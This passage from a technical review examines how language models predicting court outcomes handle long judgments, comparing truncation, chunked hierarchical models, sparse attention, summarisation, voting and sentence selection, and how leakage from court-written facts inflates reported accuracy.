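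A second experiment by Malik and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their best model split the whole judgment into fixed-length chunks and processed each one separately. They hid one chunk at a time and measured how far the probability of the predicted outcome fell. It usually fell most when the hidden chunk was near the end. This might be because part of the model had been trained only on the last 512 tokens, but a version trained on chunks from the whole document showed a similar pattern.

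Even the best way of cutting a judgment loses useful text. XLNet, another encoder, was 70.0% accurate when it was given only the last 512 tokens and 77.8% accurate as part of the model that processed every chunk.

Another option is to select sentences from the whole document. The Swiss study shortened the facts with LexRank, a program that compares every sentence with every other and keeps the ones that most resemble the rest. LexRank may discard a fact that the document mentions only once, such as a missed deadline, even if that fact decided the case. When Malik and colleagues gave their models automatic summaries of ILDC judgments, the predictions were no better than random guesses.

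### What four times as much text adds

Prasad and colleagues tested GPT-J on ILDC with two input lengths, always taking the text from the end of the judgment.

| Tokens in training | Tokens in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 74.0% |
| 512 | 2,048 | 81.9% |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 83.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model more text during testing, without retraining it. Using a larger model helped much less at 512 tokens, where GPT-J was only one point more accurate than GPT-Neo, a similar but smaller model with 1.3 billion weights. At that length, GPT-J was also less accurate than InLegalBERT (76.0%), a much smaller encoder trained on Indian legal text.

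The additional 1,536 tokens came from just before the last 512, so they probably contained more of the court's reasoning. A lawyer doesn't have that reasoning before a hearing, so entering more text then may not bring the same gain of almost 10 points.

Longer inputs helped less with the Strasbourg documents, which contain only facts, than with the Indian ones. When GPT-J predicted which articles the state had violated, its F1, pooled over all articles, rose from 0.71 to 0.75 as the input grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights, trained on 512 tokens, scored 0.68 at both test lengths. The comparison with India is rough because F1 and accuracy are different measures, but it suggests that including more of a court's reasoning helps a model more than including more facts.

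### Why one rule does not suit every court

Keeping the end of a judgment works for Indian cases, but it may not work elsewhere. Prasad and colleagues took US Supreme Court opinions at least four chunks long, with 2,048 tokens per chunk, and had GPT-J assign each case to one of 13 subject areas using one chunk at a time. It did worst with the first chunk and best with the second or third. The scores varied most for opinions of ten or more chunks, which also lose the most text when cut. A different chunk might be best for predicting who won.

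The Romanian study compared selections on two kinds of document. The first is the judge's summary of both sides' arguments, written at the end of the trial. The second is the client's plea with its supporting papers, which the bank's lawyers receive at the start. Both cover disputes over fees and appeals against debt enforcement.

The scores below are AUC values, which measure how often, as a percentage, the model gives a side a higher score in a case that side won than in a case it lost. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect.

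| Text the model read | Summaries, fees | Summaries, enforcement | Pleas, fees | Pleas, enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 78.2 | 75.3 | 68.4 | 63.8 |
| First and last 512 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| First, middle and last 512 | 78.5 | 77.9 | 63.2 | 60.5 |
| Up to 32 chunks of 256 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 65.5 |

For the fee summaries, the first 512 tokens worked about as well as any larger selection. Masala and colleagues explain that judges rewrite the arguments and usually put the strongest one for their ruling in the first part. Plaintiffs do not order their arguments this way, and longer inputs gave the best results on their fee pleas.

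The results for pleas matter most for forecasting but are the least certain. Masala and colleagues had only 236 fee pleas and 90 enforcement pleas, and the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across test runs. The scores in the table are therefore too uncertain to show which part of a plea to keep.

Reading more text can also make a model's predictions worse. A version of the Romanian encoder adapted to read 4,096 tokens at once scored 67.2 on the fee summaries, 11 points below the version that read 512. Masala and colleagues believe that about 12,000 training cases were too few for the model to learn to handle longer inputs.

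These courts differ because their documents put useful material in different places. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), a survey of search methods, says that keeping the start of a document works well when it opens with a title and an abstract, as scientific papers do. Judgments follow no such convention across courts. Even within one country, a rule for which part to keep may fail on court filings if it was chosen using published judgments. If the driver's lawyer entered the company's grounds of appeal into a model that keeps only the last 512 tokens, the model might receive the closing requests and the signature block but none of the argument.

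### What longer inputs have changed

Most judgments now fit within the input limits of large language models. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits of 39 models tested for German public authorities, most of which an authority could run on its own computers. Twenty-two of the 39 models accept about 128,000 tokens or more, ten times the length of the average US Supreme Court opinion in the test set. Nine accept about 8,000 or fewer, so that opinion would have to be cut to fit them. The longest document in the ILDC training data has 501,275 tokens, more than any of the 39 models accepts.

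The instructions and the model's answer also count towards the limit. Dalerci and colleagues reserve between 512 and 8,192 tokens for the answer, and if the document no longer fits, they cut text from its end. They used this rule in tests that included summarising Swiss court decisions. If it were used when predicting the outcomes of Indian cases, it would remove the end of the judgment, which is the part that helped BERT most.

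A model that accepts a long document may not use all of it equally. A 2024 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, cited in Lou and Shin's *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), found that language models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input and much worse when it was in the middle. In a judgment, the middle often contains the parties' arguments and the lower court's ruling.

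Newer studies outside law have mixed results. *MGAL* (2026) found the same weakness in the middle for tasks involving single words or whole paragraphs. But most models did best in the middle when filling in a missing sentence, apparently because they matched its wording to the surrounding text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that some models favour the beginning and others the end. The effect also changes with input length and can become marginal in practical search systems.

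*LooGLE v2* (2025), a benchmark that is not specific to law, tested whether models use the middle of a document by keeping the beginning and end and restoring more and more of the text between them. The score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 16.0 with 16,000 tokens to 24.2 with 128,000, so the model used some of the middle, though it still scored poorly.

None of these experiments tested judgment prediction, and some used small or older models. A developer could test a current model by moving the decisive passage of a real case around the file and checking whether the prediction changed.

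### Noise in long fact descriptions

Longer inputs also bring in more text that is irrelevant to the outcome. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) tested the effect of such text on Laya, a small encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. The test texts were artificial and non-legal, such as short descriptions of hardware faults. Khan and T surrounded each one with filler and set the input limit high enough that nothing was cut.

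A version of Laya fine-tuned on long documents answered 94% of the questions correctly when there was no filler. Its accuracy fell to 76% with 800 tokens of office notices as filler, and to 44% when the filler resembled the texts that contained the answers. A long account of a dispute contains plenty of this more misleading filler, since many of its dates, payments and letters look as if they might matter.

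Lou and Shin ran a similar test on 100 multiple-choice law exam questions, using three small OpenAI models that are well behind the best current ones. They put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after each question, or inserted two such sentences between the question's own sentences. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed.

One argument is that legal benchmarks measure the best case, because a lawyer has already removed the irrelevant details and put the facts in order. The judge has done similar work in a published judgment. People without a lawyer often bury the important facts in a long story, so a model tested on judgments will probably be less accurate for them.

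### Truncation without a warning

The user may not know that the software has cut anything. Laya normally reads up to 512 tokens, including the question and answer options. With the questions Khan and T used, that left 444 to 485 tokens for the text. Laya cuts whatever doesn't fit from the end and returns an answer as usual. The software records the cut but raises no warning, and the record doesn't show whether the missing part mattered.

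Khan and T placed the text needed for the answer at different points in documents of 1,800 tokens. When the software cut that text, the released version of Laya was right 26.4% of the time, compared with 27.0% for random guessing. Laya's average confidence was 0.57 whether the software kept or removed the text.

The version fine-tuned on long documents was right 68% of the time when the text needed to answer the question was visible. When that text was missing, the model still answered 59% of the questions with a confidence of at least 0.9, and 65% of those confident answers were wrong. A model for predicting judgments that had the same fault could give a confident prediction about a 14,000-token plea from less than 4% of its text.

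The limit on input length is sometimes a setting that can be raised. Laya's encoder can process 8,192 tokens, and raising its limit from 512 to 2,048 improved accuracy by 6 points for the released version and by 22 points for the version fine-tuned on long documents.

Developers can overlook truncation too. *ItColBERT* describes an Italian search model, again not for law, that did poorly on one collection of documents.

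*ItColBERT* (2026) reports that two rounds of further training did not help its model. The developers then found that the median document had 2,666 tokens, while the limit was 512. The software had cut every document in the collection, so the model had processed only 20.2% of the text. Splitting the documents into overlapping chunks, without retraining, improved the results more than any other change in the project.

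A test on short documents will not reveal the problem with cutting long ones. Khan and T had 1,221 ordinary test texts for Laya, but none was long enough to be cut, so they had to build longer ones to find the problem.

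## How do models read judgments longer than their input limit?

Splitting a judgment into chunks lets a model with a 512-token limit process all of it. A hierarchical model encodes the chunks one at a time, and a second, smaller network combines the results into one prediction. Researchers have also tried using forms of attention that need less computation, summarizing the judgment, taking a vote among the predictions from separate chunks, and keeping only the sentences most closely related to the law.

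### How a hierarchical model works

The best ILDC model, built by Malik and colleagues, combines the encoder XLNet with a BiGRU, a network that processes a sequence forwards and backwards, like a BiLSTM.

The software first cuts the judgment into overlapping chunks. If the judgment has L tokens, each chunk has c tokens and neighbouring chunks share o tokens, the number of chunks is:

N = (L − o) / (c − o), rounded up

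Malik and colleagues split judgments into chunks of 512 tokens, with an overlap of 100 tokens between consecutive chunks. A judgment of 5,000 tokens therefore becomes 12 chunks. The first covers tokens 1 to 512, the second tokens 413 to 924, and the last tokens 4,533 to 5,000. Because of the overlap, if a chunk ends partway through a sentence of up to 100 tokens, the next chunk contains the whole sentence.

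XLNet then converts each chunk Cᵢ into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content:

vᵢ = XLNet(Cᵢ)

The BiGRU goes through the 12 vectors in order and keeps a running summary, fᵢ, which it updates at each chunk:

fᵢ = (1 − zᵢ) × fᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is a proposed new summary, calculated from the current chunk and the previous summary. The numbers in zᵢ, each between 0 and 1, control how much of the previous summary gᵢ replaces. Training sets the weights used to calculate both, so the network can learn to keep most of its summary when a chunk adds nothing useful. A second pass, from the last chunk to the first, produces another set of summaries, bᵢ.

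An output layer turns these summaries into one probability. A common arrangement uses the final summary from each direction:

p = σ(w · [f₁₂, b₁] + a)

The weights w and a come from training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model predicts "accepted" if p is above 0.5.

Chunking also reduces computation. Full attention over 5,000 tokens compares 25 million pairs of tokens, while attention within 12 chunks of 512 compares about 3.1 million. However, XLNet never compares tokens from different chunks. If the company's promise to keep maintenance records is in one chunk and the missing records are in another, only the BiGRU can connect them, and it receives just 768 numbers for each chunk.

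Malik and colleagues trained the two networks separately. They fine-tuned XLNet on the last 512 tokens of each judgment, used it to produce vectors for every chunk, and then trained the BiGRU on those vectors. They also tried fine-tuning XLNet on all the chunks, labelling each one with the outcome of the whole case, so that a chunk listing bus routes gets the same "rejected" label as the chunk explaining why the appeal fails. This version was less accurate, but it was also trained on far fewer cases, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

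Processing every chunk instead of only the last 512 tokens raised accuracy by about 3 points for BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and by almost 8 points for XLNet. The choice of second network mattered much less. XLNet reached 77.8% accuracy with a BiGRU, 77.2% with a convolutional network, and 77.0% with a BiGRU and an added attention layer.

### MESc: guessing the missing sections

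A hierarchical model knows the order of the chunks but not which ones contain facts or arguments. Rhetorical role labelling could supply that information, but it needs judgments that people have labelled. Prasad and colleagues designed MESc to approximate it without labels, by grouping chunks that resemble one another. It has four stages:

1. Fine-tune an encoder on individual chunks, each labelled with the outcome of its document.
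2. Run every chunk through the encoder and save its vectors from the last four layers, since different layers represent the text differently.
3. Shorten the vectors and group them with HDBSCAN, a clustering program, so that each chunk gets a cluster number. Separately, pass the chunk vectors through two transformer layers, which let every chunk attend to every other, and reduce the result to one vector for the document.
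4. Join the cluster numbers to the document vector and predict the label.

If the account of the collision in the bus driver's case resembles accident descriptions in other judgments, HDBSCAN might put them all in cluster 7. The clusters have numbers but no names, and Prasad and colleagues left analyzing them to future work. They might therefore correspond to facts and arguments, or to topics such as tax and land.

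Prasad and colleagues tested MESc on four datasets. Only two of them, ILDC and the Strasbourg cases labelled with the articles the state violated, involve predicting an outcome. In one of the others, the model predicts which articles the applicant relied on, and in the other, the subject area of a US Supreme Court opinion. The scores below are macro-F1 for encoders with a 512-token limit, InLegalBERT for India and LEGAL-BERT for the rest.

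| Dataset | Encoder alone, last chunk | MESc without cluster numbers | MESc with cluster numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILDC, outcome | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| Strasbourg, articles violated | 0.487 | 0.634 | 0.651 |
| Strasbourg, articles relied on | 0.641 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| US Supreme Court, subject area | 0.536 | 0.605 | 0.621 |

Most of the improvement came from using all the chunks. The cluster numbers added between 0.4 and 1.7 points, and on ILDC the gain was about six more correct predictions out of 1,517. The reported scores are the best from several runs. When Prasad and colleagues used three transformer layers instead of two, the cluster numbers slightly lowered the pooled F1 on both Strasbourg tasks.

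MESc's overall lead over earlier systems was small too. Another InLegalBERT system had already reached a macro-F1 of 0.831 on ILDC. On the US opinions, MESc with LEGAL-BERT scored below an earlier benchmark result of 0.665.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the underlying model could read more text. GPT-J, trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens, had a macro-F1 of 0.647 for articles violated, and adding MESc raised it to 0.657 at best. For articles relied on, MESc lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.780. Prasad and colleagues write that MESc gained 2 points on the US opinions, but in their results table the score fell by about 2 points, from 0.720 to 0.697.

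They explain that most documents fit into one or two chunks of 2,048 tokens, so extra layers have little to combine. This explanation suits the Strasbourg facts, where the median document fits into one chunk, but it suits the US test opinions less well because they average more than six chunks. Among US opinions of at least four chunks, MESc generally did better than GPT-J, which read only one chunk. That shows the value of using the whole opinion when nobody knows which part matters, although GPT-J had much less text to work with.

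### SLJP and its reported gains

Madambakam and colleagues designed SLJP for Indian judgments because those documents follow no common format. SLJP splits a judgment into chunks, encodes each chunk with XLNet, and condenses it with a BiGRU. A second BiGRU condenses the chunk summaries into a document summary. The model then places the document summary after the chunk summaries and applies attention to the whole sequence. The order matches judgments that sum up the case in their last few lines.

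Neither this design nor the simpler ILDC model requires headings or section labels. Madambakam and colleagues did not compare judgments with different layouts, so their results cannot show that SLJP handles varied formats better than the ILDC model.

Their main comparison on ILDC gives SLJP 74.5% accuracy and XLNet with BiGRU 68.8%. Both models had gone through the training data 20 times, which was far too many for the simpler one. With fewer passes, the results were closer:

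| Passes through the training data | XLNet with BiGRU, rerun | SLJP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 73.6% | 75.9% |
| 20 | 68.8% | 74.5% |

The gain is about 2 points when each model's best result is compared, and these results come from single runs. SLJP's best result is also below the 77.8% that Malik and colleagues published for XLNet with BiGRU. Madambakam and colleagues say they could not reproduce that figure with the released code, so a comparison within their own setup is fairer to SLJP.

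SLJP attributes the gain to using the entire document, on the mistaken grounds that the ILDC model used only the last 512 words. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet only on the end of each judgment, but they gave the BiGRU vectors from every chunk. SLJP itself produced at most 25 chunks per ILDC judgment. At up to 512 words each, those chunks hold at most 12,800 words, far fewer than the longest test judgment contains.

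SLJP's accuracy on ILDC fell to 71.8% without the step that joins the summaries, stayed the same without the chunk summaries, and rose to 75.7% without the document summary.

SLJP's largest reported gain is on a different task, choosing which of 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code apply to a case. Its macro-F1 is 49.5 out of 100, compared with 28.5 for the previous best system, but this is probably not a real improvement. One version of SLJP had an accuracy of 96.09%, a precision of 48.04% and a recall of 50%. A model that never chose any section would get almost exactly these figures if the scoring averaged the results for "applies" and "does not apply". Its precision would be half its accuracy, its recall would be 50%, and its macro-F1 would be about 49. The main version's figures are very similar. The earlier system's score appears to be an average over the 100 sections, which is a much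 harder measure.

### Sparse attention

Another way to process a long document is sparse attention, which keeps the document in one piece but calculates fewer of the attention weights. In Longformer, each token attends mainly to its neighbours, while a few selected tokens attend to the whole document. BigBird adds links between randomly chosen tokens. With a window of 512 tokens, a 5,000-token judgment needs about 2.6 million comparisons, roughly as many as 12 separate chunks.

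The window slides along the text, so there are no hard boundaries between chunks. Information from distant passages still has to pass through several layers or through the few tokens that attend to the whole text.

The two approaches have performed about equally well. On the Strasbourg task of identifying the articles relied on, Prasad and colleagues list a pooled F1 of 81.0 for LSG (a sparse-attention method), 80.8 for an earlier hierarchical transformer and 81.6 for MESc. The earlier hierarchical transformer had the highest macro-F1, at 79.8, compared with 75.1 for LSG and 76.7 for MESc. The evidence is also limited because Malik and colleagues lacked the computing power to test Longformer on ILDC.

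### Summarising first

Summarising a long document can bring it under the limit without changing the model. Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*. They extracted the facts from ILDC judgments with a role labeller, then used four summarisers to shorten them to fit within 512 tokens: CaseSummarizer, SummaRuNNer, BertSum and LetSum. A hierarchical model received the same facts in full.

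| Encoder | Full facts, hierarchical | Best summariser | Worst summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.569 |
| InLegalBERT | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.576 |
| BERT | 0.594 | 0.559 | 0.547 |

The hierarchical model had the highest F1 with all three encoders. Its lead over the best summariser ranged from 1.4 to 3.5 points, and the smallest lead could be due to chance on a test set of this size. Two summarisers had slightly higher precision than the hierarchical model. Every method scored low because the models had only the facts.

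These summarisers are older programs that were not built to preserve what decides an appeal. Malik and colleagues used a more targeted method. They extracted legal catchphrases, ranked the sentences by them and kept up to 200 per judgment. This gave 60.1% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the same kind of network using the last 150 sentences. A similar network using the last 512 words reached 62.2%.

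### Voting over chunks

The simplest way to combine chunks is to predict an outcome from each one and take the majority. Malik and colleagues tried this with two encoders, and it did worse than using only the end of the judgment.

| Encoder | Last 512 tokens | Vote over all chunks | BiGRU over all chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 71.3% | 62.4% | 74.3% |
| XLNet | 70.0% | 59.9% | 77.8% |

A majority vote gives the chunk that introduces the parties as much influence as the one that explains the ruling. The encoders were also trained only on the ends of judgments, so the vote included their predictions on kinds of text they had not seen in training. Unlike a majority vote, a BiGRU can learn to give less weight to uninformative chunks.

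In their 2024 study, Nigam and colleagues used Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were limited to 4,096 tokens for the prompt and answer together. They split longer inputs into chunks of 2,048 words, asked the model to predict the judgment from each chunk, and took a majority vote. They counted a tie as a prediction for the appellant.

This tie rule makes the prediction depend on length. In the bus driver's case, the company is the appellant. Suppose the facts take up 2,000 words and the model predicts "dismissed", which means the driver would keep her job. A clerk then adds 1,500 words of irrelevant shift rosters, so the file now has two chunks. The model still predicts "dismissed" for the first chunk, but the second contains nothing against the company, and the model predicts "allowed" for it. The vote is tied 1 to 1, so the overall prediction changes to a win for the company.

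The effect also appears across many cases. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of answering "allowed" for each chunk, independently of the others. With two chunks, the model predicts that the appellant loses only if both answers are "dismissed", so the chance of a predicted win is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%.

| Length of the text | Chunks | Votes needed for the appellant | Chance of "allowed" |
|---|---|---|---|
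| Up to 2,048 words | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2,049 to 4,096 | 2 | 1 | 64% |
| 4,097 to 6,144 | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| 6,145 to 8,192 | 4 | 2 | 52% |

Simple splitting would divide a 2,049-word text into one full chunk and one single-word chunk, each with one vote. In practice, the answers for chunks of the same case are not independent, but any even number of chunks can still produce a tie, which favours the appellant. A developer could weight the votes by the model's confidence, or make no prediction when the votes are tied.

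Despite this flaw, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached an F1 of 0.695 from the facts alone, a higher score than any hierarchical encoder in the same study. It is much larger than those encoders, so the result is weak evidence about voting as a method.

### Keeping the sentences closest to the law

*ZipLJP* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for Chinese criminal cases, instead shortens the facts to the 20% of sentences most similar to the provisions of the criminal law. It measures similarity by using an embedding model to turn each sentence and each provision into a vector. A language model then fills in the article, charge and prison term in a fixed sentence template.

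ZipLJP selects sentences without rewriting them, though the paper calls this compression. The selection step uses an existing embedding model, so it needs no training. Users can see which sentences ZipLJP kept, which is harder with methods that compress text into vectors.

The main test used MultiLJP, a set of Chinese cases with several defendants. Its fact descriptions are on average about seven times as long as those in CAIL2018. The figures show the accuracy of Qwen2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, when fine-tuned with each kind of input.

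| Input or method | Article of law | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full facts | 87.7% | 85.4% | 32.0% |
| BigBird (sparse attention) | 78.1% | 73.6% | 48.3% |
| LLMLingua-2 (drops less informative words) | 83.1% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| Summary by Qwen-Plus, a larger language model | 92.2% | 90.6% | 57.3% |
| ZipLJP | 93.6% | 91.7% | 64.5% |

ZipLJP had the highest accuracy on all three tasks, but its selection of sentences may not be the reason. When Lou and colleagues varied the share of sentences that ZipLJP kept, accuracy was low when it kept less than 20% and similar from 20% to 100%, where nothing is removed. The gain over the "full facts" row therefore probably comes from other parts of the system, such as the fixed answer format, while the selection saves time and memory. Accuracy fell when Lou and colleagues removed the highest-ranked sentences and kept the rest, so the ranking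 does find useful material.

Choosing sentences by their similarity to a statute works best when the facts describe an offence in roughly the words of the law, as in "stole the motorcycle". It may work poorly in civil appeals. In a dismissed driver's appeal, for example, a sentence about missing maintenance records could decide the case without resembling any provision on unfair dismissal.

Lou, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to other countries in *Less is More*. Their new system, KAC, predicts the three most relevant legal provisions and looks up official explanations of them. It then scores the sentences and keeps the high-scoring ones, using the cut-off that best separates them from the rest, so the share it keeps varies from case to case. On Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases of at least 3,000 tokens, KAC raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 66.7% to 76.5%.

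Several of these results need checking. On the Swiss task, RoBERTa has a reported accuracy of 60.1% and a macro-F1 of 0.295. The task has two outcomes, so macro-F1 cannot be below 0.375 at that accuracy. Either the scoring included another category or the table contains an error. When the Swiss cases are grouped by length, the largest gains are 33.3 points for accuracy and 66.7 points for F1, which suggests that some groups contain very few cases.

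Another problem with the Chinese results is that *Less is More* reports the same six scores for LADAN, an older model, on MultiLJP as *ZipLJP* reported for it on CAIL2018. The later paper also reports much higher scores for Qwen2-7B without compression, at 91.1% for articles and 54.8% for prison terms. Compared with those scores, ZipLJP's earlier lead would be less than half as large on articles and less than a third as large on prison terms.

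### Long-input encoders at COLIEE 2025

Newer encoders accept far more text than BERT. ModernBERT, released in 2024, can process 8,192 tokens. In most of its layers, each token attends only to nearby tokens, but in some layers every token attends to every other. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a Japanese version in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025*, their entry to an annual competition in legal text processing.

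The task was to predict whether a Japanese court held the defendant liable for a civil wrong, and which of each side's arguments it accepted. The input was the undisputed facts and the two sides' arguments, already separated. About 58% of the 6,508 training cases had no undisputed facts, and some had no arguments from one side, so the system had to handle incomplete input.

Nguyen and colleagues built a hierarchical model, although ModernBERT could have processed their largest possible input in one pass. They cut every argument to 64 tokens, allowed at most 64 arguments per case, and cut the facts to 512 tokens, so the input could not exceed 64 × 64 + 512 = 4,608 tokens. ModernBERT encoded each argument separately, and a second transformer compared the arguments, using information about which side had made each one. Splitting the input by argument was still useful because the task required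 a separate answer for each argument.

This model predicted liability correctly in 63.8% of the 812 test cases. A correction rule raised accuracy to 67.1% by reversing the prediction when it conflicted with the number of arguments the model predicted each side had won. The entry came third, behind teams with 76.5% and 71.3%.

The team also tried a voting method. They grouped similar arguments into clusters, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which side won each cluster, and gave the case to the side with more wins. Accuracy was only 59.7%. Counting wins fits legal reasoning poorly because a defendant who loses on three points can still win the case on a fourth, such as the plaintiff missing the deadline to sue.

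### Does chunking help when the whole file fits?

It is unclear whether chunking still improves accuracy for models that can read a whole judgment. The GPT-J results suggest that a second network adds little once the main model can process most of the document. Similarly, when Lou and colleagues gave a model more and more of the Chinese facts, accuracy generally rose up to about 6,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly.

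Selecting sentences may still help a little. Lou and colleagues gave the sentences ZipLJP selected to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4 without fine-tuning either model. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for articles and charges and by about 1 point or less for prison terms. Macro-F1 fell in three of the six comparisons, so the shorter text may have improved predictions for common offences but worsened them for rare ones. Both models are well behind the best current ones, which may be less affected by irrelevant text.

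None of these studies compared a current model's predictions of the outcome when it read the same judgments whole, in chunks and as selected sentences. Such a test would need to report results by document length, because an average dominated by short judgments would hide any benefit for long ones. Until someone runs it, the best reasons for chunking are practical. A court that keeps its files on its own computers may have only a small model with a short input limit, and a few judgments are too long even for many large models.

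## How much of the reported accuracy comes from text written after the decision?

Models that predict the outcome of Indian appeals are most accurate when given the end of the judgment, where the court explains its decision. A litigant can't supply that text beforehand, so many researchers remove the reasoning and the order and keep the facts. But the court also writes the facts section, usually when it already knows the result. Researchers call an input leakage if it would not exist, or nobody would know it, when someone needs the prediction.

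### How the result gets into the facts

Suppose the bus driver wrote in her claim that the brakes had felt soft for a week and that she had told the depot. The company replied that nobody had reported a fault and that she had been speeding. Before the decision, a model would have both accounts. In its judgment, the court might write only: "The driver reported soft brakes on 3 March. The company has no record of inspecting them."

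The court has accepted her account and left out the alleged speeding. Neither sentence states the result, so a program that deletes phrases like "the appeal is dismissed" would keep both, and most readers could still guess from them who won.

Medvedeva and McBride quote Tippett and colleagues, who describe such facts as "highly selective summaries of the original case record" that judges tailor to fit the decision. The effect is probably weaker in appeals on a point of law, where the parties may no longer dispute the events, although the court still chooses which events to mention.

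### The survey of 171 papers

Medvedeva and McBride checked the data used in 171 English-language papers on predicting court decisions, published between 2014 and August 2023. Only 12 papers used data suitable for forecasting, and 7 of those used text. Another three papers used private data that the reviewers could not check. In most of the other 156, the model's input was the facts section, and sometimes the reasoning, of the judgment whose outcome was being predicted.

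Some reported scores are very high, such as 99% accuracy for French courts and 98% for the Strasbourg court. The 12 suitable papers reported between 56% and 79%. The two groups cover different courts and outcomes, so the difference between their scores does not measure how much accuracy comes from text written after the decision.

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, treat the survey's finding as a case of data leakage, a fault that affects hundreds of papers across the sciences. They write that the models essentially have access to the answers because the judgment text includes the verdict. That claim is too strong for studies that removed the verdict and kept only the facts, though leakage can remain there in a form that is harder to see. They also give reasons to expect low accuracy even without leakage: the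 documents rarely contain everything that matters to a case, each jurisdiction has limited data, and the law and the judges change.

A study can guard against leakage and still rely on a document that is unavailable when the prediction is needed. In *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) removed the law and verdict sections from Strasbourg judgments and predicted violations of 12 articles from the rest. They suggested that the court could use such a model to prioritise its backlog of applications. But the model used text from final judgments, which do not exist for applications in a backlog.

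O'Sullivan and Beel's results also show that court-written facts do not guarantee high accuracy. Their models were right in 68.8% of test cases, while always guessing the most common past outcome for each article was right in 86.7%. One likely reason is that they trained the models on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, then tested them on a realistic mix. For the right to a fair trial, 539 of the 595 test cases were violations.

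### The same Strasbourg cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained one set of models on the facts in final judgments and another on communicated cases, the summaries the court sends to governments before it rules. Both sets of models covered the same cases and predicted whether the court found any violation. The table gives the macro-F1 of a hierarchical BERT model trained on earlier years and tested on the year shown.

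| Year of decision | Facts from the final judgment | Communicated case |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Medvedeva and McBride cite the 2019 result, a fall from 0.92 to 0.64. That is the largest gap of the five years; in the three years before, it was 16 to 18 points. In 2019, the model was 65% accurate on communicated cases, compared with 58% for always answering "violation".

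The 2020 result is the reverse of the other four years' because the model that read final judgments did unusually badly, identifying only 38% of the violations. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in case length, vocabulary, format and the mix of countries, but found no explanation. One year does not outweigh the other four, but it shows that a high score on court-written facts can fall unexpectedly.

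The facts in the final judgments were slightly longer, averaging about 2,000 words against 1,800. To check whether length mattered, the team cut text from the middle of the judgment facts and retested a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that used short word sequences. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.83 for 2019 and fell from 0.78 to 0.77 for 2018, so the extra length does not explain the gap.

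Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the final ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. But communicated cases give only the applicant's side, so a model might do worse on them because the state's reply is missing, even if the court's account contained no hint of the result. Their experiment cannot separate these two causes. The missing reply would also fit the results, since the models that read communicated cases were better at recognising violations than non-violations.

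The type of document may also have helped the models that read the court's final texts. The "no violation" group included applications that the court had declared inadmissible on their merits. These have no judgment, so their facts presumably came from admissibility decisions. If those decisions differ from judgments in layout or style, a model could learn to recognise the type of document instead of the substance of the case. The hierarchical model read only the first eight facts, which usually cover the procedure and the applicant, so its score of 0.92 is surprisingly high. The communicated cases were all the same type of document, so a model could not use document type to predict their outcomes.

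### Complaints, briefs and lower-court decisions

Medvedeva and McBride also collected results from studies whose input predated the decision.

| Text the model read | Result |
|---|---|
| Strasbourg communicated cases | 75% accuracy, then 65 to 68% in a later study |
| Plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| Complaints in civil cases | 61% accuracy |
| Legal briefs | MCC of 0.48 |
| Lower-court decisions, German tax appeals | F1 of 0.57 |
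| Lower-court decisions, Brazilian federal courts | MCC of 0.37 |

These documents can't be ranked because the results come from different courts and use different measures. A complaint or brief also usually gives only one party's position, and a lower-court decision helps predict an appeal's outcome only if someone appeals. Losing parties who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so a model trained on appeals may be wrong about cases that weren't appealed.

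Some information that improves prediction exists only after a professional has worked on the file. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an earlier study of misconduct complaints against US lawyers, in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate. Using the complaint text alone, the models reached a weighted F1 of at most 0.52. Adding the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. Those codes existed before the bar association decided whether to investigate, but the person complaining did not have them.

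The largest test on court filings, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), sampled 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, the model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Of these cases, 34% settled, an outcome that published judgments usually leave out.

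Lera and colleagues prevented leakage in three ways:

- They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date.
- They calculated the records of judges and law firms, and the results of similar cases, only from cases that ended before the current one began.
- They trained on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested on the rest.

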